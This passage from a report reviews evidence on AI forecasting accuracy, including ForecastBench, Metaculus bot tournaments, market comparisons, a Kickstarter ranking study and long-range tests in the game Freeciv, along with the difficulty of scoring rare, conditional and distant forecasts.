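Related questions also create an incentive to gamble. Honest probabilities give the best Brier score on average, but a forecaster may be more likely to win a contest by picking one side of an uncertain election and answering every other question as if that side had won. This gives perhaps a 50 per cent chance of an excellent score and a 50 per cent chance of a terrible one. The winner of one contest about events in 2022 admitted arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Models may not do this deliberately, but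 when dozens with different biases are compared, the one at the top of the leaderboard may have been overconfident in the right direction. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a backtest from several starting dates, so that a lucky guess about one election helps in only one of the tests.

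## How accurate are models on questions that resolve soon?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Models have improved steadily since Autocast, an early forecasting test from 2022. As recently as 2024, when Karger and colleagues gave 200 ForecastBench questions to people and models, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and even the median forecast from the general public ranked ahead of every model.

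### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

Half of ForecastBench's questions are about data series, such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and usually concern one-off events, such as whether a government will fall.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 across both kinds of question, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap between superforecasters and the best models had narrowed to 0.017. The Institute estimated that closing the gap would take about another year of progress beyond the models it had tested in October, and projected parity for November 2026.

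Models probably reached parity with superforecasters a few months sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability.

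If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. The figure was about 15 per cent for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the superforecasters may still have been slightly better than those entries. The Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

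AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on data questions first, in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. The Institute thinks models may have an advantage there because the work is largely looking up figures and calculating how often similar things have happened. AI systems caught up slightly later on market questions. On 11 August, Dominus found that Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the Brier Index for these questions, where higher is better, and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

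That one-point lead depends on very little human data. Only 57 of the market questions that the 39 superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a human record that stopped in 2024. The Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and in July it announced a new round of superforecasts for the autumn. Until it has those results, ForecastBench can't show how well superforecasters would do today, when they could also use AI.

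### Bots and professionals on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. It runs tournaments for bots, which are automated forecasters that outside developers or Metaculus build around language models. Metaculus also picks ten professional forecasters, based on their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

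Metaculus turns each group into a team by combining its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. It selects the ten bots for their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions that decide the match. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

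If the bots give an event a 76 per cent chance, the professionals give it 80 per cent, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.76/0.80), or about −5. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for six tournaments.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
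| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent less. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. But the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better than the other.

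The team scores understate how well the professionals did individually. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. A firm that buys one forecasting system also gets less accuracy than the team of bots achieved. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the leading spring bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team. Adding weak bots is worse still, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

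Conditions also differed between people and bots. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had only an hour and a half. This probably favoured the people, though the short window matters less for software that can search dozens of pages in minutes.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots compete individually, support the same conclusion. A bot came third in the spring of 2026, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August, with the summer contest still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He works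 with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in the spring.

Most of these bots are specialised systems, which do better than the chatbots anyone can subscribe to. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, each of which gives a model news articles and a standard set of instructions. The best one came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers built better harnesses. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

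### Can models beat market prices?

A model can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price given in its instructions. The Institute runs some models itself, without the tools that systems like Cassi's use, and asks them identical questions with and without the price. Dominus calculates that their typical score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while simply copying the price would score about 71. Without the price, these models did little better than always answering 50 per cent. When they had the price and adjusted it, they usually made the forecast worse.

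Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price. Of these, 442 were reliably less accurate than the price, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for running so many comparisons. The test is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the instructions was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, so copying it exactly would also have scored worse than the market. But three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying that older price would have.

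Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the newer market price's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, although the two answered different questions. Neither lead looks like luck when tested individually. Dominus argues that individual tests are fair because other people had already singled out these two. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, which left little room to improve on the market.

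Other comparisons with markets are small or hard to interpret. *AIA Forecaster* reports a prospective trial on 64 markets in August 2025, too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate. Its November 2025 claim that the system matched superforecasters rests on a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, in which the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions and found it as accurate as the market. But according to Dominus, the system relied on services that track market expectations, so it could have matched the market by repeating those expectations.

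Models have a poor public record when they trade with real money. In the trial that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, models lost money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Some founders of forecasting companies say in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they have made trading profits, but their figures are unverified.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models, managers and investors to predict which of 30 new products would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products before they exist. This task resembles a business decision more closely than most forecasting questions do. The researchers chose the live American technology projects that would close soonest, among those with funding goals of at least 10,000 dollars. Every project had launched after the models' training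 cutoffs.

All the forecasters worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each product, its team and its risks. The summaries left out the product's name, any mention of Kickstarter and the amount raised so far. The researchers collected all the predictions from 31 October to 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before anyone could know the results.

Nineteen models judged the 30 projects in pairs. For each pair, a model wrote an analysis and then chose the project it thought would raise more. Each model saw every pair once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of times each project won determined its place in that model's ranking.

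The researchers recruited two groups of people. The first was 346 working managers from an online panel, who had experience of evaluating business options. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. They excluded anyone who seemed to have used AI. The second group was three current or recent MBA students with backgrounds in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without using any technology.

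The main measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted order with the actual one:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*³ − *n*),

where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random ones average 0. With four projects, swapping the first two gives differences of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

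| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not a fluke. With only 30 projects, a score below about 0.31 could easily come from guessing, so neither the managers nor the worst investor showed clear ability. Combining several forecasters, or people with models, didn't beat Gemini alone, though nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would come first.

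The evidence that models beat the managers is strong, because chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. The evidence that they beat skilled investors is weaker. The gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and three investors are too few to represent a profession. The investors also had to rank 30 projects directly. Csaszar and colleagues had the models compare projects in pairs because they consider direct ranking more prone to error, so the difference in method may partly explain why the investors did worse.

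The ranking is puzzling. Both Claude models finished near the bottom despite doing well on common benchmarks, and Google's smallest Gemma model beat a version nearly seven times its size. Either the tournament measures something other than general competence, or 30 projects are too few to rank similar models, as the researchers acknowledge. A version of GPT-5 also wrote all the summaries, which determined which facts the other participants saw. This may have helped related models, but it can't explain Gemini's win.

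The tournament is good evidence that some models can predict which products the public will back. That ability could help an investor choose among finished proposals, or a bicycle maker decide which of three new bikes to launch. But choosing a strategy involves more than ranking someone else's options. The models didn't have to propose a product, decide how much money to risk, predict how a competitor would react or work out whether a project would have raised more at a lower price. A campaign that raises a lot of money can also still make a loss if the product costs too much to make.

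### Better information or better judgement?

A forecasting agent might be more accurate than its rivals because it finds better evidence or because it draws better conclusions from the same evidence. Only the second is clearly judgement. Live tests can't easily separate the two, because the web changes between runs.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes a backtest of AI agents on 1,417 questions about subjects such as regulation, court cases, economics and diplomacy. The researchers work for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. The questions were first asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of December. For each one, the agents could search and read only about 10,000 web pages that the researchers had saved at the time, and the models' training had to end before October 2025. The researchers excluded Claude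 Opus 4.7 because it showed signs of knowing the answers.

In the first experiment, each agent did its own research, typically reading five to 20 pages in full. In the second, the models couldn't search and all received the same research summaries, which FutureSearch had prepared from the live web for an earlier study. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Model | Own research | Same supplied research |
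|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

For comparison, always forecasting the overall share of "yes" answers would have scored about 0.198.

Claude led Gemini by 0.012 when both did their own research and trailed by 0.012 when both had the same summaries, so its advantage came mainly from research. Gemini seems to have been better at judging evidence it was given. A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the supplied research to 0.129, about as good as Claude's best result. The same prompt didn't improve Claude's score when it did its own research.

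This doesn't fully separate research from judgement, because an agent has to judge what could change the outcome before it can search for it. The summaries may also have left out details that Claude would have used. A stricter test would give each model the notes that the others had collected.

Liptay and colleagues report calibration and discrimination separately, which can also show why a model did badly. GPT-5.4's discrimination rose from 0.057 to 0.068 when it received the summaries, which suggests that it had been missing useful evidence. But its calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.026, which more than cancelled the gain. Grok had the best calibration of the four when it did its own research, but it still finished last because it was poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

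Newer models also appear to judge the same evidence better. When FutureSearch gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro identical summaries and instructions, the newer model had a better Brier score (0.129 versus 0.138), and chance would not easily explain the difference.

Most of Metaculus's simple bots receive articles from the same news service and differ only in their language model, so they allow a similar comparison. In the spring, Wilson compared eight pairs of bots that used the same model with more or less reasoning, and the one that reasoned more did better in every pair. Extra reasoning did not consistently help when Cooper and colleagues asked models to rate arguments, so it may help more with forecasts than with conceptual questions. Wilson also compared 11 bots that used the same model with different search methods, and their scores were too close to rank. This is consistent with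 FutureSearch's finding, because changing the search engine matters less than changing how an agent decides what to look for.

FutureSearch then built a stronger system, using methods such as averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and correcting known biases. It scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, compared with 0.130 for Claude and 0.125 for a simple average of four agent runs. Emphasis on how the forecast might turn out wrong was among the three most prominent features of 38 per cent of the stronger system's written explanations, and of no more than 10 per cent of any single agent's. Gemini rated the explanations, and the stronger system's followed a different format, so the difference may reflect how the system writes more than why it is accurate.

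### Where models still do worse

Models have particular trouble predicting what leaders will do. At FutureSearch's request, experienced human forecasters examined 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. Some were its least accurate, and the rest were those where the stronger system had done much better, so a better forecast was possible at the time. The forecasters considered most of the 130 reasonable but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many of these errors were about whether political or business leaders would do what they said, or about what incentives those leaders had.

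One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would hold a national strike of at least seven days between mid-October and the end of 2025. Their union had just begun a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one, and its president said there would be "no going back". Claude put the chance at 72 per cent. But the president had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet again before deciding. Claude noted this during its research but left it out of its final analysis.

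The stronger system gave a probability of 30 per cent. Its reasons were that the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands, that the union usually gave the government time after a warning strike, and that the universities would soon close for Christmas. The union suspended its strike after nine days and signed an agreement in December. A board would want an adviser to be just as sceptical if the Polish manufacturer announced that it would match any foreign rival's price.

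The experts also found more technical mistakes. Claude sometimes showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then wrongly lowered its probability for a milder one. In other cases, it relied on how often something had happened before, even though the process that produced those events had changed. It also sometimes reasoned its way to an excellent forecast and then replaced it with a more conventional one.

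Newer models may make fewer of these errors. Most of the Claude Opus 5 wins that FutureSearch checked on a later leaderboard were correct predictions that something would not happen by a deadline. But the models' training ended at different times, and a model trained on more recent news can search more precisely, so better judgement may not explain all of its advantage.

Comparing a model's raw scores across subjects is a poor way to find its weaknesses, because some subjects are harder for everyone. Comparing its scores with people's on the same questions is more informative, but Metaculus has too few questions to do this for each subject.

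In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol in April. It lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones, though there were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the 5.0 figure means little. The advantage on numbers fits the results from ForecastBench, where AI systems caught up earlier on data series than on one-off events.

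Conditional questions matter more for strategy, because they ask what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. The bicycle maker wants to know whether the Polish manufacturer will cut prices if the firm enters the market. According to Alexander, who spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Institute tested such questions in about late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The staff expect gradual improvement and think models are still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They were preparing a better test in November 2026.

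Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a firm. Suppose firms usually enter Poland when demand for bicycles is rising. A model might then correctly forecast high sales if the firm enters, even though the rising demand would account for most of them. The board needs to know what difference its decision would make, but it can observe only the outcome of the option it chooses. The Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the effect that a model should have predicted.

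Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. The repeated underestimates are better evidence of bias than this single miss, since one in 20 events with a 5 per cent chance should happen.

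The results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the time horizon grows. FutureSearch's questions covered about 11 weeks, Metaculus's spring tournament covered less than five months, and the Kickstarter campaigns had weeks left to run. These periods are all much shorter than the roughly five years the bicycle maker would need to find out whether entering Poland had been a good idea.

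## How can forecasts about distant or speculative matters be tested?

A board's most important questions about the future are often the hardest to score. An evaluator would have to wait two decades to learn whether Poles own or share their bicycles in 2045. A battery fault that forces a recall of every bicycle is so unlikely that a model can be badly wrong about its probability and still look right. If the firm stays out of Poland, nobody will learn whether the local manufacturer would have cut its prices in response. Nobody can score a forecast that entering Poland would "transform" the company until someone defines the word.

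### Rare events

Suppose the true chance of a recall in any year is 1 per cent. An accurate model gives 1 per cent and an overconfident one gives 0.1 per cent. The firm should be willing to pay about ten times as much for insurance if the chance is 1 per cent than if it is 0.1 per cent. But the overconfident model gets the better Brier score in the 99 years out of 100 when there is no recall.

Its advantage in those years is tiny, at 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000099. When a recall does happen, the accurate model is ahead by 0.999² − 0.99² ≈ 0.0179. On average, the accurate model leads by

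0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099 ≈ 0.000081.

The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.00179, which is 22 times the average lead. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs

*n* = 7.84 × (0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 3,830

questions. These have to be independent, so 3,830 bicycle makers that all buy batteries from one supplier would not do. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily and would cut the requirement to about 2,100. On a test of only 50 questions, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the events happens, and then the overconfident model finishes ahead under either rule.

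### Conditions that never occur and questions nobody can settle

Evaluators usually cancel a conditional question if its condition doesn't come true. If only one firm in ten goes ahead with a launch it is considering, an evaluator needs ten times as many questions to get the same number of scores.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a strictly proper scoring rule, applied to conditional forecasts, rewards honesty only about conditions with some chance of happening. Once the board has ruled out Poland, a model's forecast of what would have happened there doesn't affect its expected score, even though the board may most want to check the advice on options it rejected.

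The usual remedy for a vague question is to name a judge in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put it at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The Institute's newer panel on AI predicts when a majority of its own members will agree that such a system exists.

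Naming a judge makes the question answerable, but the forecast is then about the judge's opinion, which is easy to confuse with what actually happens. The Institute revised a report on its panel after readers of *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind. A forecaster who expects 20 per cent of panel members to say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid isn't giving a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, and might be almost certain that the majority will say otherwise.

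### Checking forecasts against one another

An evaluator who can't compare a forecast with the outcome can still check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that Poland will abolish its subsidy by 2035, and a 60 per cent chance that the local manufacturer will close a factory if that happens. It should give 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent to both happening. If it gives 45 per cent when asked separately, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

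*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency between a model's forecasts by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against it. In one example, a model forecasting a share's return on the next day gave a 40 per cent chance to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33 per cent to a rise of up to one, and 81.67 per cent to a return in either range. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 78.33 per cent. If contracts were priced at these probabilities and paid 1 when the return fell in their range, a gambler who bought a third of a contract on each narrow range and sold a third of one on the wide range would make just over 0.011, whatever the share did.

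In one study, 15 models answered 14 logically related questions about each of 100 cases, with every question in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the inconsistencies between a model's forecasts ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times less consistent, and a genuine news headline about the company also made them less consistent. A firm that asks about Poland in several long conversations may therefore get inconsistent probabilities.

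More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some of them had finished training after the events, and a model trained on the outcomes will be both consistent and accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using only events after the training cutoffs of all the models it tested. It applied ten checks to models such as GPT-4o. Results on the conditional probability check, which the subsidy example fails, had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Results on the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

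Stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. But errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the conditional check seems to capture something more. The evidence comes from a few models that are now old.

Consistency is also much easier to achieve than accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow is perfectly consistent. One who answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the ten checks. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the model became more consistent on the checks they had used but not reliably more accurate. Training a model to pass these checks could therefore destroy their value as evidence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have also written 3,000 checks on questions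 that resolve in 2028, when researchers will be able to test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

### Near-term indicators

Some events that will happen soon bear on a distant question, and forecasts of those events can be scored, but choosing useful ones is difficult. Suppose a model gives the firm a 40 per cent chance of being profitable in Poland in 2036, and gives the local manufacturer a 50 per cent chance of opening a second factory by 2028. If the factory opens, the firm's chance falls to 20 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Based on the model's own probabilities, learning whether the factory opened would reduce its expected Brier score on the 2036 question from 0.24 to 0.20. An indicator that moved the forecast only to 39 or 41 per cent would reduce the expected score by 0.0001, so it would hardly be worth asking about.

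Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to find useful indicators of risk from advanced AI, using a method it calls conditional trees. Asking people what each indicator would mean can also show where they disagree. The Institute ran a similar pilot with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In that pilot, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society, given certain hypothetical test results.

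In 2028 an evaluator can score the model's forecast about the factory, but not the 20 and 60 per cent figures that connect the factory to the firm's profits. A model could predict every indicator correctly and be wrong about what the indicators imply. For instance, a second factory might mean that the market is growing fast enough for two firms.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with that of another skilled group, because the outcome isn't yet known. An evaluator gives the question about Polish bicycles in 2045 to two teams of people with good forecasting records, keeps the teams from communicating with each other, and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median. Members can usually best predict what careful people will conclude by examining the evidence as they would, so the reward discourages lazy or eccentric answers. The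 evaluator can also give the reward within days. The Institute used this method for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament.

Like an expert-prediction test, reciprocal scoring rewards shared mistakes. If both teams rely on the same flawed study, a forecaster who confidently repeats its findings gets full marks, and one who has found the flaw scores higher by not mentioning it.

The problem would be worse if the two teams were copies of one language model, because they would share nearly all their mistakes. Repeating a forecast has the same limitation. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, had GPT-4o-mini play a panel of experts discussing the future of generative AI over five rounds, and ran the study three times to see whether the results were similar. Repetition can show that a method is unstable, but a model with a fixed misconception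 will give the same wrong answer each time.

### The existential risk tournament

The 2022 tournament was an attempt to use these methods as well as possible. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October and brought together experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI with superforecasters, whose track records were on short-range questions. The 169 participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could win money for accuracy and persuasion.

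Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill didn't lead to the shared estimate the organisers had hoped for. The median expert ended with a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1 per cent. A later exercise brought together people who were especially sceptical or especially worried about AI, and afterwards their estimates of the risk were still 0.12 and 20 per cent respectively. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that this was unsurprising because the organisers had picked people from the two extremes. That is a fair criticism of the exercise as a test of discussion in general, but the tournament didn't select people this way, and its groups also remained far apart.

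By the time of the Institute's later analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, which allowed the Institute to compare people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the people who had been right about the near future didn't lean towards either side on extinction. With 169 people, the study would probably have detected a correlation of about 0.2, so a strong relationship is unlikely. A weaker one could have gone unnoticed, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

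The two groups were about equally accurate, even though the experts answered questions in their own fields. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

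Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, but the experts predicted faster technical change, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Four of the resolved questions were about AI's results on tests, including when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

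AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026. But if we couldn't tell from people's short-range skill whom to believe about 2100, a model's score on this year's questions is weak evidence that its forecasts about 2045 are right.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A board that consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

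The median expert on the panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, this implies a chance of about 6 per cent in the first year. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, with a computer-checked proof. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) collects other forecasts that were too low, including several of his own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds another, about METR's time horizon. Here, that is the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

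| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem | 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | 90 billion dollars (superforecasters) | 100 billion by July 2026 |
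| METR's time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The panel made the last forecast in a survey that was still open when METR published the new figure. AI advanced faster than it had before 2024, and all four errors may largely come from a single mistake, expecting it to slow down again. Todd says he often placed his own forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

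Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 per cent and the best model reached 72.6. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, they expected 62 per cent and the best model reached 82. These forecasts were also too low, but by much less.

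New evidence seems to have changed the superforecasters' minds more than argument did in 2022. On the panel's scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In spring 2026, the superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters expected that agreement by 2047 and the experts by 2050. The 2022 panel had different members and questions, so the comparison is rough.

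A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, examines a well-known scenario from 2021 that described the following five years of AI. Most of its technical predictions came true, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, but most of its political and cultural predictions didn't. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, which would make the records of people who foresaw its capabilities less relevant. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

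Anyone who looks back for a successful long-range forecaster also has to allow for luck. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions about the next decade, at least one of them will probably get all ten right. That person will seem skilled unless the evaluator also counts everyone else who guessed.

### Long-range and conditional tests of language models

Few researchers have tested language models on distant or speculative questions. Models good enough to be worth testing are only a few years old, so no ten-year forecast from them can be scored yet. Testing current models on past questions doesn't solve this, because their training data includes the outcomes, and models trained only on old text are too weak to show how current ones would perform.

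The most informative results come from forecasts about a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses recordings of 11 games of Freeciv between program-controlled civilizations. A model reads a report of about 300 lines on the game at turn 60, with maps and a history of each civilization's cities, technology and treasury. It then forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. One question might be whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers know the answer as soon as the computer has finished the game.

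The average Brier score across nine models was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50 per cent, which requires no information, would have scored 0.25, better than the models' average at 150 and 210 turns. A model that recognised its uncertainty would have moved its forecasts towards 50 per cent, so the uncertainty of the future can't explain these results. The models understood the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly.

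The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. For each civilization's treasury, they gave a figure that the true amount should fall below only 10 per cent of the time. At the two longest horizons, it fell below that figure about half the time. A board relying on such forecasts would keep far too little cash in reserve.

The best of the nine models, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.220 over all horizons, and newer models may do better. Each game produces more than 400 yes-or-no questions, so a single unexpected war could affect hundreds of answers. The models' rankings correlated at 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench's data questions and at 0.48 with an index of general capability, so there is no sign yet that the game measures a separate talent for forecasting.

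Researchers can also use the game to answer conditional questions that can't be settled in reality. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed a civilization's government to a republic in the copy, and let both versions run. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the original game, and 0.165 when the question was worded as a conditional but nothing had changed. When the government did change, its score worsened to 0.360. The conditional wording therefore doesn't explain the worse score, at least for this model. But according to Alexander, the models that the Institute tested on conditional questions in about late 2025 appeared not to fully understand what a conditional was.

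However, Lee and colleagues also report small positive "intervention gains" for all nine models, for both the change of government and a gift of 500 gold, which suggests that the models made some use of what they were told. They describe these trials as demonstrations, too small to settle the matter. Their human trial was even smaller, with ten people and 24 questions, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better.

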